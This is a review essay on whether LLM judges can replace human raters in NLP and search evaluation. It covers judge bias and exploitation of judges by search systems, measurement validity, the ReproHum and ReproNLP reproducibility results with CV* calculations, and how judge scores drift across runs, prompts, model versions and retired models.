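In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) simulated an extreme case in which search systems use the same grades that will be used to evaluate them. They reordered the results of 75 systems by a GPT-4o judge's grades, then scored the reordered results with those grades and with human assessors' grades. The reordering improved the results by the assessors' grades. But among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs on which the judge and the assessors disagreed about which system was better rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five, they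 disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the judge's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the assessors'. These inflated scores are stronger evidence than the disagreements among the top five, because scores that close together could change order by chance, especially with only 27 human-judged queries. Real developers would also seldom have the evaluator's exact grades.

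Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, disagree over who should decide which documents are relevant to a query. For TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, the US standards agency NIST employs human assessors. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o's judgements ranked the systems in almost the same order as the assessors' did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. They concluded that automatic judgements can replace manual ones for this purpose. They also tried having assessors judge only the passages that the model had not discarded as irrelevant, and having them also see the model's labels and change them if they wished. Neither method brought an obvious benefit. The study had no second group of assessors to show how closely people would have agreed with each other. Soboroff, a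 co-author, had argued the opposite two months earlier. He reasoned that searching for relevant documents and judging relevance are the same task, so a system cannot be shown to be better than the model that judges it, because it loses marks for finding a good document the model missed. Soboroff concedes that human judgements impose a similar limit, but the systems under test are likely to contain the same model as the judge. Clarke and Dietz add that the high overall agreement is partly due to weak systems, which are easy to tell apart. Among the best 20 systems, the judge and the assessors disagreed about which was better in 24% of pairs. A system that Clarke and Dietz had entered to exploit the judge came fifth under GPT-4o and 28th under the assessors.

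One reply is to use a judge that developers can't build into their systems. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* suggests a model too expensive to run inside a search engine, but concedes that developers could still run it on a few top results. Dietz considers judge panels, hidden labels and varied prompts, but argues that developers can build all of these into their systems too. Even a judge unrelated to the systems can only tell them apart by qualities it can recognise, so it will score the leading systems alike once they all have those qualities.

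Developers can also adapt to human raters, for instance by training a model on their past choices. Dietz claims that human judgement cannot become a reusable part of a system the way a language-model judge can. The difference is partly a matter of degree, but it matters in practice because new raters can object to something that no earlier rater had seen.

Dietz sets four conditions for trusting LLM judges. The judge must be independent of the systems it scores, and it should answer narrow questions instead of giving one overall grade. The evaluation should rest on human-made material that a model could not guess, such as a list of facts that a good answer must contain. Finally, researchers should collect human ratings of current systems in every round of evaluation, which makes validation a recurring expense.

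Dietz does not measure how far real systems have drifted, so the size of the problem is unknown. But better judges will not solve it, because the better a judge is, the more reason developers have to build it into their systems. Only a judge whose scores matched quality on every possible text would be safe, and researchers could not show that a judge meets this standard by testing it on past systems alone.

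### What agreement with raters can show

The arguments so far mostly treat human ratings as a sound standard. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, an earlier paper by Chehbouni and other colleagues, questions that too. It uses measurement theory, which social scientists use to turn abstract ideas such as democracy into numbers. They first define the idea and then choose a procedure for scoring it. The paper identifies four assumptions behind the use of LLM judges and tests each against different kinds of validity.

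| Assumption | Usual support for it | Question from measurement theory |
|---|---|---|
| Judges can stand in for people | Their scores correlate with raters' scores | Were the raters' scores valid? (convergent validity) |
| Judges are capable evaluators | They follow instructions and explain their scores | Does a fluency score reflect fluency and not relevance? (discriminant validity) Is the explanation true or only plausible? (face validity) |
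| Judges work at any scale | Developers can use them throughout training and testing | Does a high score predict good results in use, or only similarity to the judge? (predictive validity) |
| Judges are cheap | They cost less than crowd workers | What happens when a whole field relies on them, and who bears the other costs? (consequential validity) |

The paper's main example is SummEval, a set of rated summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. Its raters saw five summaries together and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, which the instructions defined as the quality of individual sentences. One later study gave its judge a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech problem, and also tried a scale from 1 to 100. A third gave no definition. Although all three studies used the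 SummEval ratings as the standard, their correlations aren't directly comparable because each gave its judge different instructions.

Human evaluation has the same faults as language-model judges. Raters have biases too, and the paper cites a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found missing definitions and vague instructions. If the raters' scores are not valid, a judge's agreement with them, high or low, does not show whether the judge is valid. The critique is therefore a case for more careful measurement, whoever does the rating. In later work, Chehbouni and colleagues offer 45 questions for researchers who use a judge, including who the evaluation is for, how they validated their criteria and whether they should be measuring the concept at all. Most of these would be equally useful to a team hiring raters.

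A better judge would answer the doubts about capability, for example by no longer confusing fluency with relevance, but it could not make up for researchers who have not decided what they mean by fluency. The usual validation also might not show that the judge was better. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* observes that if human labels are the standard, researchers cannot detect when a model surpasses human raters, because every disagreement counts as the model's error. Researchers can settle a disagreement about a fact by going back to the evidence, and in the TREC study of source support that check often favoured GPT-4o. But when a judge and a group of readers disagree about whether a story is enjoyable, the only further evidence is the response of more readers.

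## How well human evaluations reproduce

The case for LLM judges starts from the premise that human evaluation is hard to reproduce. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues say that a basic requirement of an evaluation is that repeating it supports the same conclusions, but that NLP researchers virtually never check whether human evaluations meet this requirement. Belz's team and laboratories around the world set out to check in the ReproHum project.

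If human evaluations don't reproduce, human ratings are a weaker standard than their defenders suppose. The evidence for LLM judges would also be weaker, because the studies that validate them rely on human ratings.

### Looking for evaluations to repeat

The ReproHum team originally planned a controlled experiment in which two laboratories would repeat each evaluation. They would choose a balanced set of evaluations so that they could compare small groups of raters with large ones, easy tasks with hard ones, and trained or expert raters with others. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the search for suitable evaluations.

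Researchers searched papers from a leading conference and a leading journal, published from 2018 to mid-2022, for the terms "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177 papers. They dropped 61, including papers that only discussed human evaluation, studies that needed specialists such as doctors, and studies that would have cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments. Of the remaining 116 papers, fewer than 5% gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. In 59 papers it was unclear how many people had taken part, and in 37 what kind of people they were.

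The team therefore wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers. Even after reminders, it got no reply about 71 of them. For another 16, the researchers replied but could not supply the texts shown to raters or the form the raters had filled in, usually because a graduate student had run the study and then left, and nobody had kept the files. Correspondence stalled for eight more papers, and the team rejected one as too different from the rest. That left 20 papers containing 28 experiments. After more rounds of questions, the team had full details of 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the original 116 papers.

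This 13% is the share of papers whose evaluations a determined team could try to repeat, whether or not the results would hold up. Most of the other papers dropped out because their authors did not answer. Their data may have been sound, but nobody else can check it.

Belz and colleagues then chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them. They list six kinds:

- The published figures contained mistakes that made systems look better or worse than they were.
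- The number of texts in the paper did not match the files.
- The researchers meant to shuffle the texts but did it wrongly.
- The paper reported that all raters had done equal amounts of work, while the files showed very different amounts.
- The researchers gave attention checks to only some raters. They stopped those who failed from continuing but kept the ratings they had already given.
- The researchers combined ratings by choosing a preferred rater's judgement instead of taking an average.

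Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are. These six came from researchers who had kept their files and answered questions, so there is no reason to expect other experiments to have fewer flaws.

Thomson, Reiter and Belz later wrote a journal article about common flaws in human evaluations. Reiter (2024), in *common flaws in nlp evaluation experiments*, blames a research culture that undervalues running and reporting experiments carefully, and suspects that evaluations with automatic metrics may be just as bad. His suspicion is plausible because few of the six flaws depend on who does the rating. A researcher can copy the wrong figure into a paper or lose track of which texts were scored, whether the scores come from teachers or a language model.

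The team also dropped its plan for a controlled experiment, because the search found too few usable studies to cover the combinations it wanted to compare, and because correcting a flaw would make the repeat differ from the original. The team decided instead to standardise and correct evaluations first, and then have two laboratories run each one.

### Measuring the spread with CV*

Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out a way to measure how closely repeated results agree. The usual statistic is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. With only two or three results it tends to come out too low, so CV* adds two corrections:

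CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s*\* / |*m*|

Here *n* is the number of results and *m* is their mean. To get *s*\*, researchers divide the ordinary standard deviation *s* by a factor that depends only on *n*, which is 0.798 for two results and 0.886 for three. If the rating scale does not start at 0, they first shift the scores so that it does. Otherwise a gap of one point would look much smaller on a scale from 101 to 105 than on a scale from 1 to 5, because the mean would be larger.

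A worked case comes from Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. ReproNLP was a yearly exercise in which laboratories repeated published evaluations and reported the results in a common format. One of the originals was by Yao and colleagues, who had built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Five raters scored the readability of its output from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.71. When five other people repeated the evaluation, the average was 3.85. The calculation runs as follows:

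1. Shifted to a scale that starts at 0, the scores are 3.71 and 2.85, and their mean is 3.28.
2. The standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, so *s* = 0.86 / 1.414 = 0.608.
3. The correction for two results gives *s*\* = 0.608 / 0.798 = 0.762.
4. CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/8) × 0.762 / 3.28 = 26.14.

For two results, the corrections and the √2 almost cancel out, so CV* is approximately the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their mean. Here, the scores from the two groups of raters differed by about 26% of their mean.

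Belz and colleagues call a CV* of up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They based these bands on the reproductions collected so far, so "good" means good for a human evaluation, not necessarily precise enough to support a particular conclusion. In *QRA++*, Belz puts the limit for good at about 12 for human evaluation but about 1 for automatic metrics applied to identical outputs. Some biological measurements vary as much as human ratings do. Values below 10% are typical for tests on enzymes, and 20–50% for tests on cells or living animals.

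### Why scores and rankings can disagree

Yao and colleagues had raters score their own system, a baseline system, and the dataset's reference questions and answers. All three scored lower in the repeat evaluation.

| Output rated | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference questions and answers | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| Baseline system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |

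The new raters were stricter, but they ranked the three in the same order. A team that only wants to know whether the new system beats the baseline would get the same answer from either group. But comparing scores between papers could be badly misleading. The original raters gave the machine's output 4.71, which is higher than the 4.38 the new raters gave the reference texts, although both groups preferred the reference texts.

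Belz and colleagues therefore also report the share of system pairs that two evaluations put in the same order. For Yao and colleagues' study, all three pairs were in the same order. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random rankings of three systems would match completely one time in six.

Rankings can also change when the scores barely do. Gu and colleagues had four raters compare summaries by two systems, MemSum and NeuSum, and reported each system's average rank, where 1 is best. MemSum came first, with 1.38 to NeuSum's 1.57. One repeat of the evaluation also ranked MemSum first, with 1.27 to 1.33, but another ranked NeuSum first, with 1.46 to MemSum's 1.49. The repeat that reversed the order had scores closer to the original (a CV* of 23.25) than the repeat that confirmed it (43.46). When two systems are nearly equal, a few judgements can decide which comes first.

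Results can also reproduce poorly on both measures at once. A repeat of Gabriel and colleagues' study of news headlines reversed the order of all three systems on overall quality, with an average CV* of 44.83. On whether the text was socially acceptable, the original and the repeat had a CV* of 10.46 and agreed on the order of two of the three pairs of systems. Reproducibility can therefore differ between two questions in the same study, so it makes little sense to ask whether human evaluation in general, or even a single study, is reproducible.

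### The ReproNLP results, 2023 to 2025

The last round of ReproNLP repeated parts of six studies, by Bai et al., Hosking and Lapata, Yao et al., Reif et al., Gu et al. and August et al. The next table lists the studies from most to least reproducible by CV*, averaged over the systems in each study.

| Original study | What raters did | Raters (original / repeats) | Mean CV* | System pairs in the same order |
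|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai | Picked the most and least informative of four summaries | 7 / 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata | Picked which of two texts was closer in meaning to the input | Unknown / 120 / 120 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Yao | Scored readability from 1 to 5 | 5 / 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif | Scored how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 / 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
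| Gu | Picked the better of two summaries | 4 / 4 / 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| August | Checked definitions of scientific terms for errors | 2 / 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

The repeat of Bai and colleagues' evaluation matched its original more closely than any other repeat in ReproNLP. Each system's score was the share of times raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. The four systems scored 0.26, 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18 in the original, and 0.25, 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19 in the repeat.

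August and colleagues' evaluation, by contrast, reproduced poorly. In each study, two raters looked for factual errors in definitions written by three systems, and could use the internet to check them. Counting only errors that both raters found, the original study reported errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions. The repeat reported 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system that had clearly been the best became the worst by a small margin. When errors found by only one rater were also counted, the rate in the repeat was 78% for all three systems. Belz and colleagues suggest that the original is probably nearer the truth, partly because a check with LLM judges supported it. A reader of either study alone would have had no sign that another pair of raters could produce such different results.

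The order of the systems also changed in the repeat of Reif and colleagues' study. A system that paraphrases sentences had the highest score in the original, 90.29, and the lowest in the repeat, 45.81.

Across the three rounds from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues list 26 results, each for one quality in one study. With the limits set at exactly 10 and 30, eight are good, 13 are medium and five are poor. The worst, at 149.72, comes from a study by Kasner and Dusek in which two raters counted redundancies in each text. Two counts have to differ about sevenfold to produce a CV* that high. The next worst, at 84.78, is for a count of statements that contradicted the data a text was based on. The same study's count of supported facts scored 11.88. This contrast may be partly arithmetic, because CV* divides by the mean. If two raters average 0.1 and 0.3 errors per text, the CV* is about 100, even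 though their counts differ by only one error in every five texts.

The 26 results are a small and uneven sample. Eight come from two sets of authors. Some results rest on one repeat and others on two, so their CV* values are not strictly comparable. All 26 come from studies that someone was able to repeat. If careful researchers are more likely to keep their files, the typical human evaluation reproduces less well than these.

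### Designs that went with better results

Evaluations with more raters tended to reproduce better. With one exception, the count of contradicted facts, every study with seven or more raters had a CV* below 23. This makes sense, since one unusually strict rater has less influence on an average of many. Small groups can also reproduce well. Lin and colleagues used three raters in the original and in each repeat, and their three CV* values were 2.83, 7.18 and 9.89. Researchers also often divide the texts among large groups of crowd workers, so fewer people judge each text than take part in the study.

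Evaluations that gave raters few possible answers also tended to have better results. Seven of the results below 11 came from evaluations with at most three options. Few options did not guarantee a good result, as August and colleagues' yes-or-no question shows. Castro Ferreira and colleagues used a seven-point scale for clarity, with 60 raters, and still reached 3.44.

The average CV* was 16.35 for relative ratings, in which people compare texts, and 23.06 for direct ratings, in which they score one text at a time. Belz and colleagues say only that relative ratings seem to reproduce better, and even that may be too strong, because two very poor results raise the average for direct ratings. The median is 20.48 for the 11 relative evaluations and 18.16 for the 10 direct ones, so the typical relative evaluation did no better.

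In the repeat of Yao and colleagues' study, a strict group of raters lowered every score. That cannot happen in relative designs where raters choose the best and worst of four texts, because the scores always average zero. This constraint partly explains the low CV*, but not why the two groups also ranked Bai and colleagues' four systems identically.

These factors are hard to separate because they occur together. Three studies measured whether a text kept its original meaning. Two used relative ratings and scored 4.11 and 6.15, while Reif and colleagues used direct ratings and scored 29.86. The two relative studies also had 120 and 180 raters in each repeat, compared with six in the direct study, and gave raters two answers to choose from instead of a scale from 0 to 100. Hosking and Lapata wrote both relative studies, one of them with a third author, and used much the same design in each.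 We therefore can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. ReproHum first planned a controlled experiment that might have separated these factors, but missing information made it impossible.

The difficulty of the question probably matters as well. Belz and colleagues note that mentally demanding tasks, such as checking whether a scientific definition is true, have tended to reproduce worse than simple ones in several rounds. A question can also be unclear. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) describes a repeat of a fluency evaluation in which the researchers also recruited a wider range of people, asked the same people again later, and tried a different definition of fluency. They concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its task may have been quite ambiguous. A team can correct both problems without giving up human raters.

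### How much of the problem lies with raters

Many published human evaluations are therefore hard to reproduce. Replacing the raters would not necessarily solve the problem, because the failures have different causes.

Missing files, wrong figures and badly shuffled texts are researchers' mistakes, and they also occur in automated evaluation. In *QRA++*, Belz compares eight runs, by five groups, of an experiment in automatic essay scoring that used no raters to evaluate the systems. The average CV* was 10.95, and two runs put a pair of systems in the same order only 66% of the time. Among four runs with the same test data and random seed, the figures were 8.72 and 71%. The groups had rerun the systems as well as the scoring, so the metric was not the only source of variation. Still, these results would count as good or medium for a human evaluation, but Belz considers them worse than they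 should be for an automatic one.

Other failures do come from using human raters, who differ in how strict they are. More raters, simpler choices and clearer definitions can reduce the effect. This need not be expensive, since Bai and colleagues got their result with seven people and 60 texts per system. But a simpler question may leave out what the researchers wanted to know, such as whether even the best of four summaries is good enough to use. And checking a scientific definition is hard whatever form the answer takes. For questions like these, a team may have to accept more variation or pay for many more ratings.

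Common practice is still far from the better designs. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, researchers read in full 284 papers on long machine-written texts from conferences in 2024 and 2025. Among papers that stated the number of raters, the median was three. No paper used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The researchers looked for 20 details that another team would want to know and expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of them, but more than half reported seven or fewer. About half included the guidelines that raters followed, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals. These figures overstate how thorough the reporting was, since the researchers gave credit for any information, however little.

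Reporting has improved, though slowly. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. In a test on 41 other papers, the model's labels agreed with the final human labels about as well as two human readers agreed with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606 against 0.585). The readers disagreed most where papers described their methods vaguely. Papers usually reported how they had recruited annotators (90%) and how many texts the annotators had labelled (86%), but seldom whether the annotators had training (19%) or how well they knew the language (24%).

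In 2022 the main NLP conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about such matters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump in reporting afterwards. Reporting had been rising since 2018 and continued to rise, but more slowly, perhaps because the checklist only formalised habits that were already spreading. The checklist also relies on authors to describe their own work, and *Illusions of the Gold Standard* notes that reviewers rarely check the answers. Throughout the period, papers reported human evaluations of models less fully than they reported human labelling for new datasets.

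Belz and colleagues recommend that researchers record every evaluation on a standard datasheet and use more standardised designs. They warn that authors can fill in the datasheet and still leave room for misunderstanding, so they suggest that someone outside the team try to fill it in from the paper and see where they get stuck. Reiter would start with reviewers, at least at journals, who could reject experiments that are carelessly run or reported.

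## How well language-model judgements reproduce

Chiang and Lee's main argument for LLM judges was that a paper can specify a judge exactly, so another team can ask it the same questions. That team may still get different results. A model can answer the same question differently when asked again, and the team may word the prompt differently, choose another scale or use a newer version of the model. The provider may also have withdrawn the model.

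Researchers' own mistakes can also make results hard to reproduce, as happened with an earlier generation of automatic metrics. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, reran four metrics that compare meanings using BERT, a 2018 language model that anyone can download, and found problems with three of them. The BaryScore team had reported an average correlation with human ratings of 0.721 in one test, compared with 0.657 for an older metric, MoverScore. When Chen and colleagues ran both, each scored 0.720. The MoverScore team had prepared the text differently for two of its seven language pairs, but neither its paper nor its code showed this. Another team had compared its metric with the wrong column of a data file, which raised the metric's score by 5 points.

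### Repeated calls to the same model

At temperature 0, a model should always pick the most probable next word, so identical prompts should get identical answers. Ayyagari (2026) tested this in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models as judges on Google's cloud platform. Each judge rated the answers of ten chatbots ten times at temperature 0, and the platform reported the same model version throughout.

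How often a verdict changed between runs (the flip rate) depended heavily on the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of Gemini's verdicts never changed, but on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the flip rate was about 40%.

Much of this noise averaged out in the rankings. With Gemini as the judge, the leading chatbots were the same in all ten runs, although some chatbots with adjacent ranks in the middle of the table swapped places. The Sonnet judges were less consistent. The chatbots in their top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs that Ayyagari compared.

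Ayyagari did not establish the cause. One likely explanation is that computers round numbers as they add them up, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with how many other requests the provider is processing at the same time. If two verdicts are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the total can change which one the model gives.

Asking the same model to score the same text again adds fairly little variation. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. Differences between repeated scores from the same model made up 7.8% of the total variance. Differences in how strict the models were made up 16.7%, and disagreements between models about particular essays made up another 14.3%. The models ran at temperature 0.7, which adds some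 randomness. In a smaller test at temperature 0, one model's scores did not vary.

### Prompts and scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 120 judges by combining ten models with three prompts and four rating scales. Each judge rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, a judge's average score typically differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. But changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic".

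In a second task, the judges checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the kind of mistake they made depended on the prompt and the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. A detailed prompt lowered this share by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Asking the models to reason less affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

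The accuracy figure makes the judges look better than they are. The prompt gave each judge the correct answer to compare with, and for 553 of the 600 items, the researchers treated a verdict as true because at least 90% of the judge designs had reached it. The task was also much narrower than rating the quality of a text.

A team can control its prompt and scale, and another team can copy them, but it has to copy them word for word. Sunkavalli reworded the scoring instructions without meaning to change their content, then ranked the models again from most lenient to strictest. The ranking hardly changed for the Portuguese essays (Kendall's τ of 0.89 between the two versions) but changed considerably for a set of English ones (0.56). A paper that only summarises its prompt therefore leaves out wording that can affect the scores.

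### New model versions

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined what happens when a team replaces its judge with the developer's next version. They compared three pairs of open-weight models, having the old and new version in each pair score the same proposals for machine-learning research. They fixed each version by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the model's files. The table gives the results for 220 proposals per pair, or 300 for Mistral. The second column is in standard deviations.

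| Old and new version | Change in average score | Agreement on order (τ) | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 lower (could be chance) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 0.18 | 59% |

Some of this turnover is noise, because the models ran at temperature 0.6. But when a single version scored the same proposals again, its scores agreed much more closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 to 0.93.

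The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so a researcher who read only the explanations could have missed the failure. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. The same model did not have this problem when it scored code reviews.

If a new version of a judge is only more lenient, as was mostly the case with Qwen, a team can correct for this by adjusting the scores. Adjustment cannot restore the old order if the new version ranks the proposals differently, or recover differences that no longer appear in its scores. Zhang and Yang therefore suggest testing a new version with about 200 calls on texts of known quality before using it.

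A new version of a judge model does not always make a measurable difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on three sets of paired answers that people had judged. Accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points between one release and the next, and none of the differences was statistically significant. By contrast, moving from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion raised accuracy on one set from 46% to 62%. These tests compare overall accuracy, so two releases could score the same and still disagree about many individual texts.

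In Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, all five version changes made the judge measurably stricter or more lenient. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the average score moved by +45, −133, −19, +125 and −71 points. The largest drop came between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and a school that switched between them would have seen its students' average fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. Scoring 100 essays with known human scores under each version removed almost all of this gap on average.

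Sunkavalli preregistered a prediction of "silent drift", in which a new model version would become stricter or more lenient but agree with human scores as much as before. A team that monitored only agreement would miss such a change. The results refuted the prediction, because agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. The fifth was inconclusive.

The study compared models with different names, although the term "silent drift" could suggest that a provider had altered a model without changing its name. Sunkavalli checked for hidden changes by having every judge score the same 12 essays at intervals. The checks gave no sign that any model in the five comparisons had changed during the study, but the checks covered only a short period.

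### Withdrawn models

Claude Sonnet 4 scored the study's Portuguese essays but not the English ones. Between the two parts of the study, the provider classed the model as a legacy model and cut off accounts like Sunkavalli's, so all 12 requests to score the English essays failed. Ayyagari gave up a planned comparison of two Gemini Pro versions when the platform withdrew the older one.

Nobody can now rerun the studies in the two founding papers on LLM judges as specified, because text-davinci-003 is no longer available. Chiang and Lee relied mainly on this model, and it was also the best judge overall in Ostheimer and colleagues' study. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* gave customers six months to stop using it, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that it shut down on 4 January 2024. Microsoft also hosted the model, but its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* set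 a retirement date of 14 June 2024.

OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a "drop-in replacement", meaning that customers' software would keep working. It was a different model trained in a similar way, so it was not guaranteed to give the same scores. OpenAI later scheduled its shutdown for 28 September 2026.

Researchers can still run the open-weight models from the two studies if they have the same model files. But these were mostly the weaker judges, so nobody can rerun the experiments that gave LLM judges the most support.

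More recent studies will soon depend on retired models too. Upadhyay and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge search results, as did Clarke and Dietz. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The first dated version of GPT-5, from August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but a reader who wants to check a paper is unlikely to buy it.

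### Comparing like with like

A judge changing 5% of its verdicts between runs and human evaluations reproducing with a CV* of 30 are results from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show that the judge is far more reproducible. Running a model again is like asking one rater to score the same texts with no memory of the first time, whereas the ReproNLP laboratories recruited new raters, which is more like changing the model.

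Changing the model can change the scores a lot. The English essays in Sunkavalli's study came with scores from two trained raters, whose averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, depending on the set of essays. The averages of the strictest and most lenient of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. The models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters on a measure that allows for there being 11 models and only two raters.

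However, trained essay markers are an unusually strict comparison. NLP researchers more often use raters with little training, and a new group of such raters can also give very different scores. In the repeat of Yao and colleagues' study, the new raters scored the system lower than the original raters had, by about 22% of the scale.

Switching judges can also change how systems rank. Ayyagari listed 15 results expected from chatbots' public rankings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held with every judge that tested them.

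Models and raters are not exactly comparable. Averaging over more raters makes a human score steadier, but researchers usually pick a few models for convenience rather than as a sample of all possible judges. A team that keeps a model's files can also repeat its judgements exactly, which isn't possible with human raters, but the repeat won't show whether the result depends on that particular judge.

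### Judge panels and conflicting human evaluations

The results in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) can be used to compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the raters on the same texts. The paper uses three published evaluations, of explanations for fact-checks, summaries of meetings and reports of basketball games. Two laboratories had repeated each evaluation, and only one of the two repeats agreed strongly with the original.

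Huidrom and Belz built 12 judge panels from eight open-weight models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. Each panel had as many models as the original study had raters per text, and the models received nearly the same instructions as the raters. In all three cases, the panels agreed with one another, with the original study and with the same one of the two repeats. The result was less clear for the grammar of the basketball reports, where the panels also had weak positive correlations with the other repeat.

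Huidrom and Belz conclude that the dissenting repeat is more likely to be the misleading one. The dissenting scores for the meeting summaries had almost no correlation with any others, and they suggest that a programming error may have separated the scores from the texts. For the basketball reports, the order was partly reversed, and they suggest that someone could have mixed up plus and minus signs. They did not confirm either explanation.

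For the fact-check explanations, three human raters or three models ranked the output of three systems by how well it covered the important points, with 1 as the best rank. Huidrom and Belz do not report CV* for their panels, but their published averages are enough to calculate it. The table shows these averages minus 1, so that the scale starts at 0. The human columns cover the original study and its two repeats.

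| System | Three human groups | CV* | Three judge panels | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just | 0.46, 0.58, 1.18 | 63.7 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.78 | 4.3 |
| Explain-MT | 0.71, 0.83, 0.63 | 17.0 | 0.84, 1.02, 0.89 | 12.4 |
| Explain-Extr | 0.88, 1.03, 0.93 | 9.9 | 0.97, 1.08, 1.14 | 9.9 |
| Mean | | 30.2 | | 8.9 |

On this measure, changing the panel altered the scores much less than changing the raters did. But nearly all of the difference comes from one score, the 1.18 given to the system called Just in the repeat that disagreed. Without that system, the means would be about 13 for people and 11 for panels. Also, Huidrom and Belz chose these studies because the repeats had conflicting results, so the human figure is probably higher than for a typical evaluation.

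The panels were not independent either. Two of them shared two of their three models, and all three contained a model from the Llama family. Their scores were also close to 1, the middle of the shifted scale. Judges that ranked texts at random would give every system an average near 1, so panels of such judges would have a CV* near zero. Just beat Explain-MT by 0.25 in both human studies that agreed, but one of the panels separated them by only 0.01.

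Panels can also differ considerably in their scores, as they did on the meeting summaries. Nine panels rated the best system, HMNet, on a scale from 1 to 5, and their averages ranged from 3.24 to 4.30. The three human groups gave it 3.52, 2.20 and 2.68. The panels' scores still correlated with the original study's at between 0.89 and 0.97, partly because the comparison included human-written summaries, which the panels and the original raters all scored well above the rest. Among the six systems alone, the correlations fall to between about 0.2 and 0.6. The original raters ranked PGN(DALL) second of the six, but eight of the nine panels ranked it last. The panels still agreed better with the second repeat than with the dissenting one, but they would have been a poor guide to which of the weaker systems was best.

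Belz and colleagues ran the same kind of check in ReproNLP 2025 on the three studies whose repeats had disagreed with the original or with each other. For August and colleagues' study of scientific definitions, the judges found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' output. The original study had also found large differences between the systems, in the same order, but the repeat had found them nearly equal. When the researchers counted every error found by at least one rater or judge, the judges' scores were closer to the repeat's (CV* 13.41) than to the original's (35.18), though their order still matched the original.

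In Gu and colleagues' comparison of two summarisers, the language-model judges picked the same winner as the original study and the repeat that had confirmed it. But the average ranks were almost equal, at 1.33 for MemSum and 1.35 for NeuSum. With only two systems, random guessing would also have had an even chance of picking that winner.

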